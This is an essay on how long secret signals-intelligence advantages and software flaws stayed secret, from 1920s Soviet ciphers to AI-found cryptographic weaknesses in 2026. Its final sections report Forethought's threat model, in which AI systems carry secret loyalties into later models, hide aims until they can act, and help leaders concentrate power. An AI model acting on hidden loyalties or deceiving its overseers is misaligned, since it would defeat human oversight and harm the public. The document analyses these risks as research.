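Tordella worried most that exposing the companies would discourage others from helping American intelligence for years. Customers did sue the companies, and a House subcommittee publicly berated their executives. But Snider, who later became the CIA's inspector general, saw companies continue to cooperate with agencies, with more lawyers involved and written agreements signed by the officials responsible. He also thought the NSA became especially scrupulous about Americans' communications. He was judging the results of his own investigation, two years before the September 2001 attacks.

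## How long advantages lasted and how they ended

SHAMROCK ended in 1975, and the Americans whose telegrams it had collected learned about it the same year. Most secret access doesn't end and become known so close together. The holder may lose access years before the target realises it existed, or keep some of it after the target finds out, and the public may not hear about it for decades. So there are three durations to measure: how long the holder could read the messages, how long the target didn't know, and how long the public didn't know.

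### Three clocks

| Access (holder) | Worked | Target found out | Public found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet diplomatic ciphers (Britain) | About 1920–1927, with breaks | 1920, 1923 and 1927 | 1920 |
| Japanese diplomatic codes (US) | 1920–1929 | 1931 | 1931 |
| Enigma (Britain) | 1940–1945, with gaps | 1970s | 1974 |
| JN-25 (US) | Mainly 1942–1945, with gaps | After the war | Partly in 1945, widely in 1967 |
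| Soviet military and other ciphers (US) | Mid-1940s–1948 | By 1948 | 1990s |
| Wartime Soviet cables, Venona (US) | 1946–1980 | By about 1948 | 1995 |
| American naval ciphers, Walker ring (Soviet Union) | Late 1960s–1985 | 1985 | 1985 |
| Soviet undersea cable (US) | Early 1970s–1981 | 1980 | 1986 |
| Crypto AG (US and West Germany) | 1970–2018 | Varied, many not until 2020 | Rumours from 1982, documents in 2020 |
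| Telegrams, SHAMROCK (US) | 1945–1975 | 1975 | 1975 |

Some of these dates are approximate, because a target can suspect for years before it knows.

In six of the ten cases, the access ended for a reason other than the target discovering it. Germany and Japan surrendered while the Allies were still reading their messages. The American government itself closed Yardley's bureau, SHAMROCK and Venona, and the CIA sold Crypto AG after public ciphers had made the firm much less useful.

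Targets ended the other four advantages after someone on the holder's side, or close to it, gave the secret away. None did so by studying its own losses. Moscow learned of one advantage from British ministers and of two from Americans who worked in signals intelligence. The US Navy learned that the Soviets had its keys because a spy's former wife called the FBI.

Of the three durations, the first limits how much the holder can gain, the second determines how long the target keeps writing candidly, and the third determines how long the holder can avoid answering for what it did. When a government listens to its own citizens, the targets are part of the public, so the second and third tend to end together.

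### Ministers who quoted decrypts

Britain lost its access to Soviet diplomatic messages because its own ministers kept quoting them. Britain founded the Government Code and Cypher School (GC&CS), which later became GCHQ, in 1919, and it was soon reading these messages. They showed that Moscow was paying left-wing extremists in Britain and trying to subvert India, and ministers quoted them to embarrass the Soviets into stopping.

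Bokša's *The evolution of the British secret service* describes what happened after the British government disclosed decrypted Soviet messages. In August 1920 the prime minister, David Lloyd George, let newspapers print some of the decrypts. By December all Soviet radio traffic had disappeared. It returned in March 1921 in a better cipher, which GC&CS broke within weeks. The codebreakers sent ministers the new decrypts with a warning that "if intelligence is used for publicity it will be lost to us". In 1923 the government used decrypts in a protest to the Soviet foreign minister anyway. The Soviets changed their cipher again, and GC&CS needed several months just to identify the type of system.

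The third disclosure followed a police raid on Arcos, a Soviet trading company in London, on 12 May 1927. The government suspected the company of being a front for subversion, but according to Bokša, the police found no evidence of this. The government decided to break off relations with Moscow, and published a selection of intercepted telegrams to justify the decision and partly to cover its embarrassment. In the Commons debate on 26 May, a government supporter quoted a telegram that the Soviet chargé d'affaires in London had sent to Moscow eight days earlier (Hansard, 1927). *British Intelligence and the Breach with Russia in 1927* (Andrew, 1982) identifies this telegram as an intercept.

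Opposition members suspected the government of using forgeries. One of them asked the foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, whether another of the published telegrams had a signature. Chamberlain gave the signature, serial number and opening words, and added a final paragraph that the government hadn't published (Hansard, *Russian Documents*). The home secretary, teased by another member about his sources, replied, "I admit that our information is pretty good."

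In 1917 the German investigators assumed that anyone who could read the Zimmermann telegram would publish its serial number to prove it was real. Captain Hall took care not to give Germany that kind of proof, but Chamberlain gave it to the Soviets. A government that uses a decrypt in a public argument faces this problem whenever its opponents doubt it, because the details that convince a sceptic also reveal to the target which message leaked.

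After ministers read decrypted Soviet telegrams aloud in Parliament, the Soviets switched their diplomatic messages to one-time pads. Bokša, following Andrew, reports that British codebreakers then read almost no high-grade Soviet diplomatic messages for the next twenty years. Alastair Denniston, the head of GC&CS, wrote bitterly that the government had found it "necessary to compromise our work beyond question". The government had also wasted some unusually good sources. *British SIGINT and the Bear, 1919-1941* (McKay, 1997) explains that GC&CS had got so many Soviet telegrams from the post office in Peking that it could solve whole tables of the digits that disguised them. Some of the decrypts read in Parliament came from these telegrams.

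GC&CS had regained access to Soviet messages after both earlier disclosures, which may have misled ministers into thinking a third would do little lasting harm. But each recovery depended on the Soviets choosing another cipher that GC&CS could break, and the Soviets could always choose a better one. From 1930, however, the British could read messages on the separate radio network that Moscow used to direct foreign communist parties.

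The disclosures also made GC&CS too secretive. In 1923 the armed services wanted it to approach university mathematicians who could join the organisation if war came. It refused because this would make the organisation too well known, and did not agree until 1938. By then it had very little time to find people who could work on Enigma.

### A book, a lawsuit and a newspaper

Herbert Yardley revealed his codebreaking bureau's access to foreign messages after the US government had already given it up. According to *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*, the State Department stopped funding the bureau in 1929. The usual explanation is that the new secretary of state, Henry Stimson, thought it unethical to read other countries' messages. The bureau had paid wages in cash from a secret payroll, so Yardley had no pension or civil service protection when the Depression began. He declined an Army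 job at half his old salary, and in June 1931 he published *The American Black Chamber*, which described how the bureau had read Japan's messages during the Washington Naval Conference.

The book sold thousands of copies in Japan and nearly caused a government crisis. Critics blamed the foreign minister, who had been ambassador in Washington during the conference and hadn't changed the code. His ministry asked to buy 138 copies to warn its embassies and legations, and soon began replacing its hand ciphers with a machine. In October the US Navy reported that one foreign power had completely changed its naval systems, and that reconstructing them would take all its codebreakers at least two years.

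The book probably caused only part of this loss. The Japanese navy had already developed the machine, so the foreign ministry might soon have adopted it anyway. The US Army didn't start work on the ministry's machine ciphers until 1936, and then solved them fairly quickly. Much of the delay therefore came from a shortage of codebreakers, which had more to do with Stimson's decision than with Yardley's book. Yardley had warned in 1920 that if the Japanese found out, they might change their codes so violently "that we could never read them".

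Frank Rowlett, one of the best American codebreakers of the period, thought Yardley's book "helped us a lot more than it hurt us". Nedved (2023) agrees in *The Impact of Herbert O. Yardley*, arguing that Yardley's book alerted the United States to the weakness of its own ciphers. That is plausible, although a private warning might have done the same without alerting Japan.

Revealing past codebreaking successes can make future ones harder. According to NSA's *The Room 40 Compromise* (1960), an American lawyer gained access in London in 1925 to more than 10,000 of the Admiralty's decrypts from the First World War. He took several hundred home and in 1927 handed them to the German government in a lawsuit. The messages were too old to harm German operations, but within weeks the German army and foreign ministry started urgent programmes to improve their ciphers. The NSA credits these programmes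 with far greater use of one-time pads and with the Enigma plugboard, a panel of cables that swapped pairs of letters. The plugboard greatly increased the number of possible keys and made Enigma much harder to break in the Second World War.

The *Chicago Tribune* published its Midway story in June 1942, when the Americans still badly needed the access. Prados (2017) traces the story to Stanley Johnston, a reporter who had survived the sinking of the carrier *Lexington*. On the ship home, he got hold of the contents of a message from Admiral Nimitz listing the Japanese ships heading for Midway. The newspaper's list matched the message so closely that it repeated the Navy's mistakes. An editor added that the information came from naval intelligence.

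In August the attorney general announced that a grand jury would hear the case against the *Tribune*. But Admiral King refused to let any naval intelligence officers testify, because a trial would publicise the story and give the Japanese more chances to notice it. The jurors therefore never learned why the story mattered, and they refused to indict anyone.

Codebreakers at Pearl Harbor thought the 1942 Tribune story had already prompted the Japanese to change their codes. U.S. Naval Institute (2007) reports that the Japanese changed their main naval code, JN-25, on 15 August, only two months after the previous change, and that the Americans needed nearly four months to break it again. But the historian Elliot Carlson, interviewed in *1942 Tribune story implied Americans cracked Japanese code* (Rosenberg-Douglas, 2017), concludes that the change had nothing to do with the newspaper. He argues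 that the Japanese would have replaced JN-25 altogether if they had realised the Americans were reading it, and they never did.

Carlson's argument doesn't rule out that a vague suspicion led the Japanese to change part of the code early. But the code's earlier history supports him. According to *Breaking of JN-25* (Oleson, 2021), the Japanese replaced one of the code's two books in mid-1941 and again that August, long before the *Tribune* printed anything, so a two-month gap between changes was not new.

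### Insiders

During 1948 the Soviet Union changed its ciphers, communications procedures and equipment. American codebreakers, who had been reading many of its messages, could read almost none of the new ones. They called the loss Black Friday, although it happened over several months (CIA, 2001).

The most likely cause was William Weisband, a Soviet agent who worked as a Russian translator at Arlington Hall, the Army's codebreaking headquarters near Washington. Gonzalez (2020), in *William Weisband*, describes how Weisband learned about work outside his job by befriending people with access to sensitive material and sitting near the secretary who typed up the important results. The Army's compartments kept him off the Venona project, but he could still walk around the building.

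The strongest evidence against Weisband is a 1949 report by Soviet intelligence, which said that material from "Zhora", his cover name, had allowed the service to make American decryption much less effective. An intelligence service has some reason to exaggerate what its agents achieve, but the dates fit. NSA's *Days of Bourbon* is slightly more cautious, saying that Weisband "probably" alerted the Soviets.

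Gonzalez argues that if the United States had kept its access, it would most likely have seen the Soviets supplying North Korea, and that this might have helped it avoid the Korean War. The claim about seeing the supplies is reasonable, since most of North Korea's military supplies came from the Soviet Union. The claim about avoiding the war is much more speculative, because Washington would also have had to recognise the shipments as preparations for an invasion and find a way to deter it.

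Investigators identified Weisband in 1950, but the government didn't try him for espionage because it feared that a trial would reveal even more. He spent a year in prison for contempt of court. According to topsecretumbra's *The Greatest Intelligence Disaster in U.S. History*, the government then refused to discuss the case publicly for nearly 50 years. For most of that time, the American public didn't know what had happened, although American and Soviet intelligence both did.

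Changing ciphers could not protect Soviet messages that the Americans had already copied. The Venona codebreakers kept working on the wartime cables until 1980, more than thirty years after Moscow learned of the project, although the information became more dated every year.

Ronald Pelton needed even less access than Weisband. He had left the NSA in 1979, short of money, and early in 1980 he went to the Soviet embassy in Washington to sell what he remembered. He knew about a device that American submarines had placed on a Soviet naval cable in the Sea of Okhotsk. Divers returned periodically to collect its recordings. In 1981 an American submarine found the device gone, but the NSA didn't identify Pelton until a KGB officer defected in 1985. The FBI had a recording of a call he had made to the embassy, and former colleagues recognised his voice. The Soviets already had the device, so a trial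 would reveal less. This time the government did prosecute, and Pelton received a life sentence.

John Walker's spy ring lasted longer than either man's betrayal. It was exposed by his former wife, Barbara, rather than by an audit of naval ciphers. She had known for years that he was a spy when she reported him to the FBI in November 1984, but she did not know that he had also recruited their son. Agents arrested Walker the following May. The KGB could control how carefully it met him and how it used the keys he supplied, but not whether his former wife reported him.

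Edward Snowden gave NSA documents to journalists in 2013, so the public and many foreign targets learned about the agency's programmes at the same time. Whether the NSA kept each kind of access depended on who could stop it. Google and other companies encrypted more of the traffic between their data centres, which made tapping the cables much less useful. The NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records stopped in 2015 after Congress changed the law. But in 2018 and 2024 Congress renewed the law that compelled American companies to hand over foreign targets' messages. Many of these targets kept using American services even though they knew about the access and could have avoided those companies.

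American officials said Snowden had gravely damaged intelligence on terrorists and foreign armies. They may be partly right, but they kept most of their evidence secret, so outsiders can't tell the sources that stopped working from those that officials feared losing.

### The fourth wheel

On 1 February 1942, the German navy's Atlantic U-boats began using an Enigma machine with a fourth wheel, and Bletchley Park could not read their messages for most of the year. The navy had adopted the machine as a general precaution, without realising that anyone had been reading its messages.

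The fourth wheel could take 26 positions, so a Bombe search that had taken one day might now take almost a month. A German operator had used the wheel by mistake in December 1941, and Bletchley Park's codebreakers had worked out its wiring from his error, but they couldn't search the settings fast enough.

The codebreakers began reading U-boat messages again in December 1942, with help from a capture. On 30 October British sailors had boarded the sinking submarine *U-559* and passed out a book of codes for short weather reports before two of them drowned. The fourth wheel had multiplied the work of finding the machine's settings by 26. But the codebreakers found that U-boats enciphered the weather reports with this wheel in a neutral position, so the new four-wheel machine worked like the old three-wheel one. They could use the reports to find the settings of the other three wheels, and then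 had to try only the 26 positions of the fourth on ordinary messages.

Keeping the secret can't prevent this kind of loss. The holder's best protection is to understand the next system before the old one disappears. This takes people and machines that may seem unnecessary while the access still works.

### Stolen tools

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. The best known, EternalBlue, used a flaw in how Windows computers share files. The *Washington Post* later reported that the NSA had used it for more than five years. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017, apparently after the NSA warned the company, and the Shadow Brokers published the tool a month later.

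On 12 May an attack known as WannaCry combined EternalBlue with software that encrypted victims' files and demanded a ransom. It spread by itself to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted roughly a third of England's hospital trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. A fix had been available for almost two months, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

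A software flaw stays useful after it becomes public because millions of people and organisations have to install the fix, whereas a foreign ministry can replace its cipher with a single order. During those two months the NSA lost exclusive use of the flaw, but anyone could still break into computers that lacked the fix.

A thief can also use a stolen hacking tool against the original holder's own hospitals and companies, whereas a foreign power that learns its cipher has been broken doesn't usually gain the ability to break anyone else's. The thief may not need to break into the agency that made the tool. The security company Symantec reported in 2019 that another hacking group had used versions of some of the same tools in 2016, before the Shadow Brokers released them. Symantec thought the group might have copied the tools after observing them in an attack.

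### When others make the same discovery

How soon other people make the same discovery varies a great deal, as two cases from cryptography show.

At GCHQ, James Ellis worked out by 1970 that two people could communicate secretly without first agreeing on a key, but he couldn't find a practical way to do it. Clifford Cocks found one in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. GCHQ kept all this secret and made little use of it. In California, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, along with a method equivalent to Williamson's. Three researchers at MIT announced a method equivalent to Cocks's in 1977. GCHQ's lead lasted between about two and six years, depending on which step is counted. The public didn't learn that GCHQ had been first until 1997.

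The other secret was differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking ciphers. An attacker takes pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and studies how their encrypted versions differ. If some differences are more common than others, they reveal information about the key. Engineers at IBM discovered this by 1974 while designing the cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard. The NSA already knew about the method and asked them to keep it secret. The engineers strengthened the cipher against the attack without explaining why. The Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method in 1990, at least 16 years after IBM discovered it, and in 1994 one of the cipher's designers at IBM confirmed the earlier discovery.

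Public-key cryptography may have been rediscovered sooner because more people wanted it. Companies were connecting their computers and needed a way to exchange keys, so anyone in the field could see the problem. Far fewer people outside government were trying to break modern ciphers in 1974, and IBM's designers had agreed to keep what they had found secret. The secret agencies' lead seems to have shrunk once an academic field had formed. In 1993 the Japanese researcher Mitsuru Matsui published another powerful attack, linear cryptanalysis, and there is no sign that the designers of the Data Encryption Standard had specially protected it against this attack.

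Two cases are too few to show how long a secret lead usually lasts, but they fit Axelrod and Iliev's point about zero-days that a secret lasts for less time when more people are looking for it.

### How long zero-days last

Software flaws are common enough that researchers can measure how long they stay secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart for the research organisation RAND, examined about 200 zero-days and the exploits (programs that take advantage of them) that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. The flaws lasted an average of 6.9 years from first private discovery to public disclosure. In a typical year, outsiders independently found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of the flaws in such a collection.

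Federal Times' *New study on software vulnerabilities could be resource for policymakers* (2017) reports that the median time to write a working exploit was 22 days. A flaw with an average lifespan was therefore usable for about 99 percent of that time.

The flaws' lifespans varied widely around the average. SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown 'zero-day' flaws hang around a long time* (2017) reports that a quarter of the flaws lasted less than 1.51 years and another quarter more than 9.5. If every flaw faced the same risk of exposure each year regardless of its age, an average of 6.9 years would mean that a quarter lasted less than 2.0 years and a quarter more than 9.6, which is close to the reported figures. If the risk is in fact roughly constant, a flaw that has stayed secret for five years is about as likely to survive the next year as one found yesterday.

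If the 5.7 percent were the only risk and stayed constant, the average life would be about 17 years (1/0.057). The two headline figures therefore can't both describe one constant risk. They come from different calculations and shouldn't be converted into each other.

RAND's sample was also unusual. Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* notes that the researchers didn't name the source of their data. A group that collects exploits to use or sell will probably prefer flaws it expects to last. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that the study measured how often flaws became public, whereas a government that keeps a flaw secret mainly worries that a rival will secretly find it too. The public rate could overstate this danger, because a rival agency is only one of many groups looking, or understate it, because a rival that finds the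 flaw won't announce it.

A larger study from later in 2017 found much more rediscovery. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris looked at more than 4,300 flaws in browsers, Android phones and other widely used software, and estimated that more than one person independently found 15 to 20 percent of them within a year. People had reported these flaws to the software's makers, so the flaws may have been easier to find than the ones in RAND's collection.

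The difference matters to anyone keeping a stockpile. If a holder has 20 flaws with independent risks of rediscovery, the chance that none is rediscovered within a year is about 31 percent (0.943^20) at an annual rate of 5.7 percent, and about 2 percent at 17.5 percent. Both studies date from before AI systems could find flaws well, so neither measures the current rate.

### The advantages nobody knows about

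About 40 percent of the flaws in RAND's sample were still unknown to the public, and the researchers could include these by treating each one's age as the minimum time it would stay secret. Historians can't do this with intelligence advantages that are still secret, because they don't know how many there are or when they began.

The historical record can badly understate how long secret advantages last, because it omits those that are still secret. Suppose ten secret advantages began in 1970. Five lasted five years each before scandals exposed them, and the other five, still secret, will last sixty. A historian writing in 2026 would find only the first five and conclude that such advantages last five years on average, when the true average is 32.5 years.

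Agencies also deliberately withhold much of their history. GCHQ let the historian John Ferris use its archives to write its authorised history, but according to the Jersey Evening Post, he couldn't see anything on diplomatic intelligence after 1945, or on technical matters that might still be relevant. One would expect to find the longest-lived successes in those records. The published cases also come mostly from Britain and the United States, which have declassified far more than Russia or China.

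There is also some bias in the other direction, because the record is missing many short advantages. An agency that broke into a minor cipher for three weeks and then lost access may never have written it down. But nobody would have much reason to hide short advantages for fifty years, and the missing long ones matter more for judging how long a well-kept secret could last.

The record of why advantages were lost is probably distorted too. A spy's arrest can lead to a trial, newspaper stories and eventually a book. But when a ministry replaces an old cipher on schedule and a foreign agency loses its access, the ministry doesn't know about the loss, and the agency has no reason to disclose it.

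## What AI had made possible by December 2026

The studies of how long software flaws stay secret date from 2017, when finding a flaw and learning to exploit it generally took a skilled person. By the end of 2026, AI could do much of this work. Two AI companies had also found weaknesses in the mathematics that protects the internet, but neither had reported being able to read internet traffic.

### Claude Mythos Preview

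In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software, with a head start of about two months. On 9 June it launched a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

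The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence for this leap in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, which in April was roughly where the earlier trend would have put it in November. It was unclear whether Mythos was much better in practice at finding flaws.

Someone who wants lasting secret access to a system probably cares more about finding flaws than about writing exploits quickly. In RAND's collection, writing an exploit took so little of a typical flaw's life that writing it instantly would have gained almost nothing. Speed matters more once a flaw is public and attackers are racing to use it before everyone installs the fix. It would also matter to anyone trying to enter many different systems at once, because each may need its own exploit.

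### HAWK and AES

In July, Anthropic published two cryptanalysis results from Mythos. The more important one was an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. A signature scheme proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it, so someone who breaks one can forge messages but can't necessarily read them. Nobody had deployed HAWK, though it was fairly far along in standardization.

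The attack roughly halved HAWK's security, measured in bits. If breaking a scheme takes 2^128 steps, for example, halving the bits reduces this to 2^64. At a trillion steps a second, that would cut the time from about ten billion billion years to about seven months. Doubling the key size would restore the security but make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main appeal.

The other result concerned AES, the standard cipher that protects most stored and transmitted data. AES scrambles data in 10, 12 or 14 rounds, depending on key size. Researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much margin the full cipher has. Mythos modestly improved on a 2013 attack against a seven-round version. The improved attack would still require the target to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion messages a second.

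Anthropic's staff appear to have given the model little detailed guidance. They mostly told it to find something and kept it working. The attack on HAWK applied tools that cryptographers already had, but more thoroughly, and used no fundamentally new mathematics. This suggests that some weaknesses survived because too few experts had looked for them, and AI can relieve that shortage.

Models also produce many results that look right but are wrong, so someone has to check them. Anyone could check the HAWK attack by running it, because it recovered keys from a deliberately weakened version of the scheme within hours. Experts had to check the AES result on paper. A small group with few cryptographers could therefore be fairly confident of a break it could test, but would struggle to judge a more theoretical one.

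In October the cryptographer Matthew Green warned that AI might vastly outperform people at breaking ciphers of every kind. Schneier (2026), in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, was more optimistic because cryptographers tend to over-engineer their designs. The July attack on AES, for example, fell three rounds short of even the smallest full version. His argument seems weaker for public-key cryptography, which depends on a few mathematical problems being hard. Larger keys can make up for a partial attack like the one on HAWK, but not for a shortcut that solves the underlying problem quickly.

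### The warnings of December

On 30 November Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum cryptography standards. The research described a theoretical attack that would need a quantum computer. According to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, the company had shared the results with outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them. Anthropic said the results had no practical consequences for today's security systems but lowered its long-term confidence in some kinds of lattice.

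Two days later, the NSA urged the operators of America's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", and that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. In a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Neither announcement named the companies or the affected systems.

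Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Apple, backed the government's call the same day. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes the mathematician Edoardo Persichetti as saying that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, said that the NSA did not mean the lattice research, though many people had assumed it did. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) quotes him as saying that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, but he wouldn't say which ones.

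On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that the discoveries were theirs. Their researchers had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the new post-quantum standards. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the government promptly, but outsiders can't check this without the dates.

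Both companies also said they would move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. An executive order in June had given federal agencies until 2030 to change how their most important systems exchange keys, and until 2031 to change those systems' digital signatures.

The companies had reported mathematical weaknesses, which don't necessarily let anyone read people's messages. The attack on seven-round AES, for example, is real but useless to an eavesdropper. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods but didn't say that anyone had broken them.

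The weaknesses may not be far from a working attack, however. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. He doesn't say how much they would need. If an attack took a large share of a leading company's computers, a few people would find it hard to attempt without their colleagues noticing, but a much smaller share would be easier to hide.

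### A secret kept since the summer

The government and the companies had been discussing the matter privately since the summer. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The government asked them to pause. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and build on it.

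Published accounts differ on which companies complied. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all three had paused. A Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two unnamed people who said all three had. One of them said Anthropic's work had been in a holding pattern since October, and both said Google's had effectively stopped in November. The NSA, Anthropic and Google didn't respond to Reuters. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that the government was right to make the decisions about such research. The NSA was considering further restrictions on it.

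Anthropic's lattice papers came out during the reported pause. This could still be consistent with a pause, since the company may have done the research earlier, and the government saw the results before publication.

The secret lasted for months even though it involved at least three companies and several parts of government. Hundreds of people may have known something about it, though there is no public count. It then became public within a week. One news outlet reported OpenAI's pause on 30 November. The NSA then issued its own warning, sooner than even the companies expected, and on 3 December another outlet reported that the NSA had requested the pauses.

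The government's dealings with AI companies extend beyond this episode. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He likens this to a secret regulatory regime. Such an overseer might notice that a company had a dangerous new capability, but outsiders would struggle to tell whether the overseer was restricting the capability's use or acquiring it.

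### How far behind other models were

Companies can keep a capability exclusive only until someone else has a model that is good enough. Open-weight models limit how long that can last, because anyone can download and run them and their developers can't control how people use them afterwards. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) used benchmark scores to measure how far they trailed closed models on 3 December. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

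The gap was wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (16 October 2026). One of Reuters's unnamed sources cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind American ones. That is close to Raschka's general figure but may be too low for hacking.

These figures start from the best models that the public can use, so they leave out the time a company keeps a model to itself. Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses with models they hadn't released. Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use about two months after the restricted Mythos Preview. If the cybersecurity gap applied to that model too, an open-weight equivalent would arrive eight or nine months after Mythos's restricted release. Anthropic also had Mythos for some time before April, so its own lead would be longer.

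Benchmarks are only a rough guide to when someone will make a particular discovery. A less capable model might find the same weakness with more computing power or better guidance on where to look. After the December announcements, every codebreaking agency in the world also had public evidence that there was something to find, which it had lacked in the summer.

### Comparison with older secrets

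The closest precedent is differential cryptanalysis, which IBM kept secret at the NSA's request while strengthening its own cipher against it. In 2026 AI companies found cryptographic weaknesses, consulted the government about what to disclose, and urged everyone to adopt stronger cryptography without giving the details. Unlike IBM, they told the public that there was a problem.

The NSA turned out to have known about differential cryptanalysis before IBM did. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the agency also knew beforehand about the weaknesses found in 2026, and says only people with access to classified information can answer. Whitehouse called the discovery new, but an agency that had been secretly using it would be unlikely to say so. The NSA's advice to abandon the affected methods is evidence that it had no valuable access to lose, but only weak evidence,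 because any such access would probably not have lasted long once two companies had found the weaknesses.

Private companies found the weaknesses during routine tests and then told a government. If the NSA didn't already know, the companies could decide until then whether anyone in government would find out. With Enigma and JN-25, governments employed the codebreakers and decided which outsiders to tell. British officials learned of the weaknesses from the Americans through classified channels, and Cloudflare, which helps run much of the internet, was also briefed, according to its chief executive. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy, and that academic cryptographers have mostly stayed silent.

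A second party also found weaknesses unusually soon after the first. GCHQ's lead in public-key cryptography lasted at least two years, and academics published differential cryptanalysis about 16 years after IBM discovered it. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they made their discoveries in recent months, but they haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses.

The two discoveries probably came so close together because both companies' models had become good enough at about the same time. If two groups had each been equally likely to make such a discovery at any time in the past twenty years, the chance of their discoveries falling within six months of each other would be only about 5 percent (1 − 0.975^2). If that is why the discoveries came so close together, any other developer whose models reach the same level may find the weaknesses too, whether or not it tells anyone.

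## How far AI would change the historical pattern

In the historical cases, gaining access to communications was seldom the hardest part. Those who had access also needed staff to read the messages and keep quiet about them, and ships, police or votes to act on what they learned. Forethought's April 2025 report, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the most detailed case that AI could remove many of these needs too.

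*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a useful standard for judging arguments that concentrated access to AI will permanently disempower people. Concentrated access isn't sufficient evidence by itself, so anyone who makes this argument also has to explain why the mechanisms that normally correct abuses would fail.

### Forethought's threat model

Even a dictator depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who may refuse orders. Forethought argues that AI could take over their jobs and be loyal only to an institution's leaders. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario, an army facing a foreign rival hurriedly replaces its soldiers with robots. The robots follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which they should obey when the two conflict.

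AI could also have secret loyalties, like a human spy. Forethought worries most about company leaders here, because a secretly loyal model could pass the loyalty on to later models it helped build. An army might then be testing a model several generations after the one first given the loyalty. By April 2025, researchers had trained models to hide an aim until they could act on it, but Forethought thought such deception was still easy to detect and would be very difficult to insert into a leading model unnoticed.

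Exclusive access makes both problems worse. If a company's leaders have much better AI than its auditors, the auditors may not be able to find a secret loyalty. Forethought expects that fewer companies will be able to build the best models as costs rise. Inside each company, AI could replace the researchers who now need access to those models, so that only a few senior people would still have access.

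The threat model depends on AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as hacking and military planning, and controls robots well enough to replace soldiers. The discoveries of 2026 suggest that AI is much closer to this level in cryptanalysis than on the battlefield.

### Fewer people who could talk

Replacing staff with AI would reduce the number of people able to leak. Suppose again that each insider has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the secret in a given year. Over ten years, a secret known to a thousand insiders would almost certainly leak, while one known to five would have about a 5 percent chance of leaking (1 − 0.999^50).

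History suggests that replacing intelligence staff with AI could prevent some leaks but not others. William Weisband and Ronald Pelton betrayed secrets they had learned through jobs in American signals intelligence, and an agency that ran on AI might never have hired them. But Britain lost its access to Soviet messages in the 1920s because ministers quoted them in public, and AI can't replace the people who want to use the intelligence.

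People may also be more willing to reveal a plan to take power at home than a wartime secret like Ultra. If each of five people who knew of such a plan had a 10 percent chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would reveal it that year would be about 41 percent.

It is less clear how much protection human staff provide by refusing orders. Forethought calls reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power throughout history, but in signals intelligence it was often weak. American telegraph companies handed over their customers' messages for thirty years, although their own lawyers advised against it. The Crypto AG engineers who caused its secret owners the most trouble were mostly just trying to build good machines. But these cases probably understate how often people refuse, because operations that nobody would join leave little evidence.

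AI might also refuse to help concentrate power. *PowerBench* (2026) notes that Anthropic's policies forbid helping with the illegitimate concentration of power, and that OpenAI's forbid helping to erode civic participation. PowerBench measures how much a model helps users who want to shift power, and whether this depends on the user's identity, the language of the request, and whom it affects. It cites Piedrahita and colleagues, who found that eight models favoured democratic leaders but became more favourable to authoritarian ones when prompted in Mandarin.

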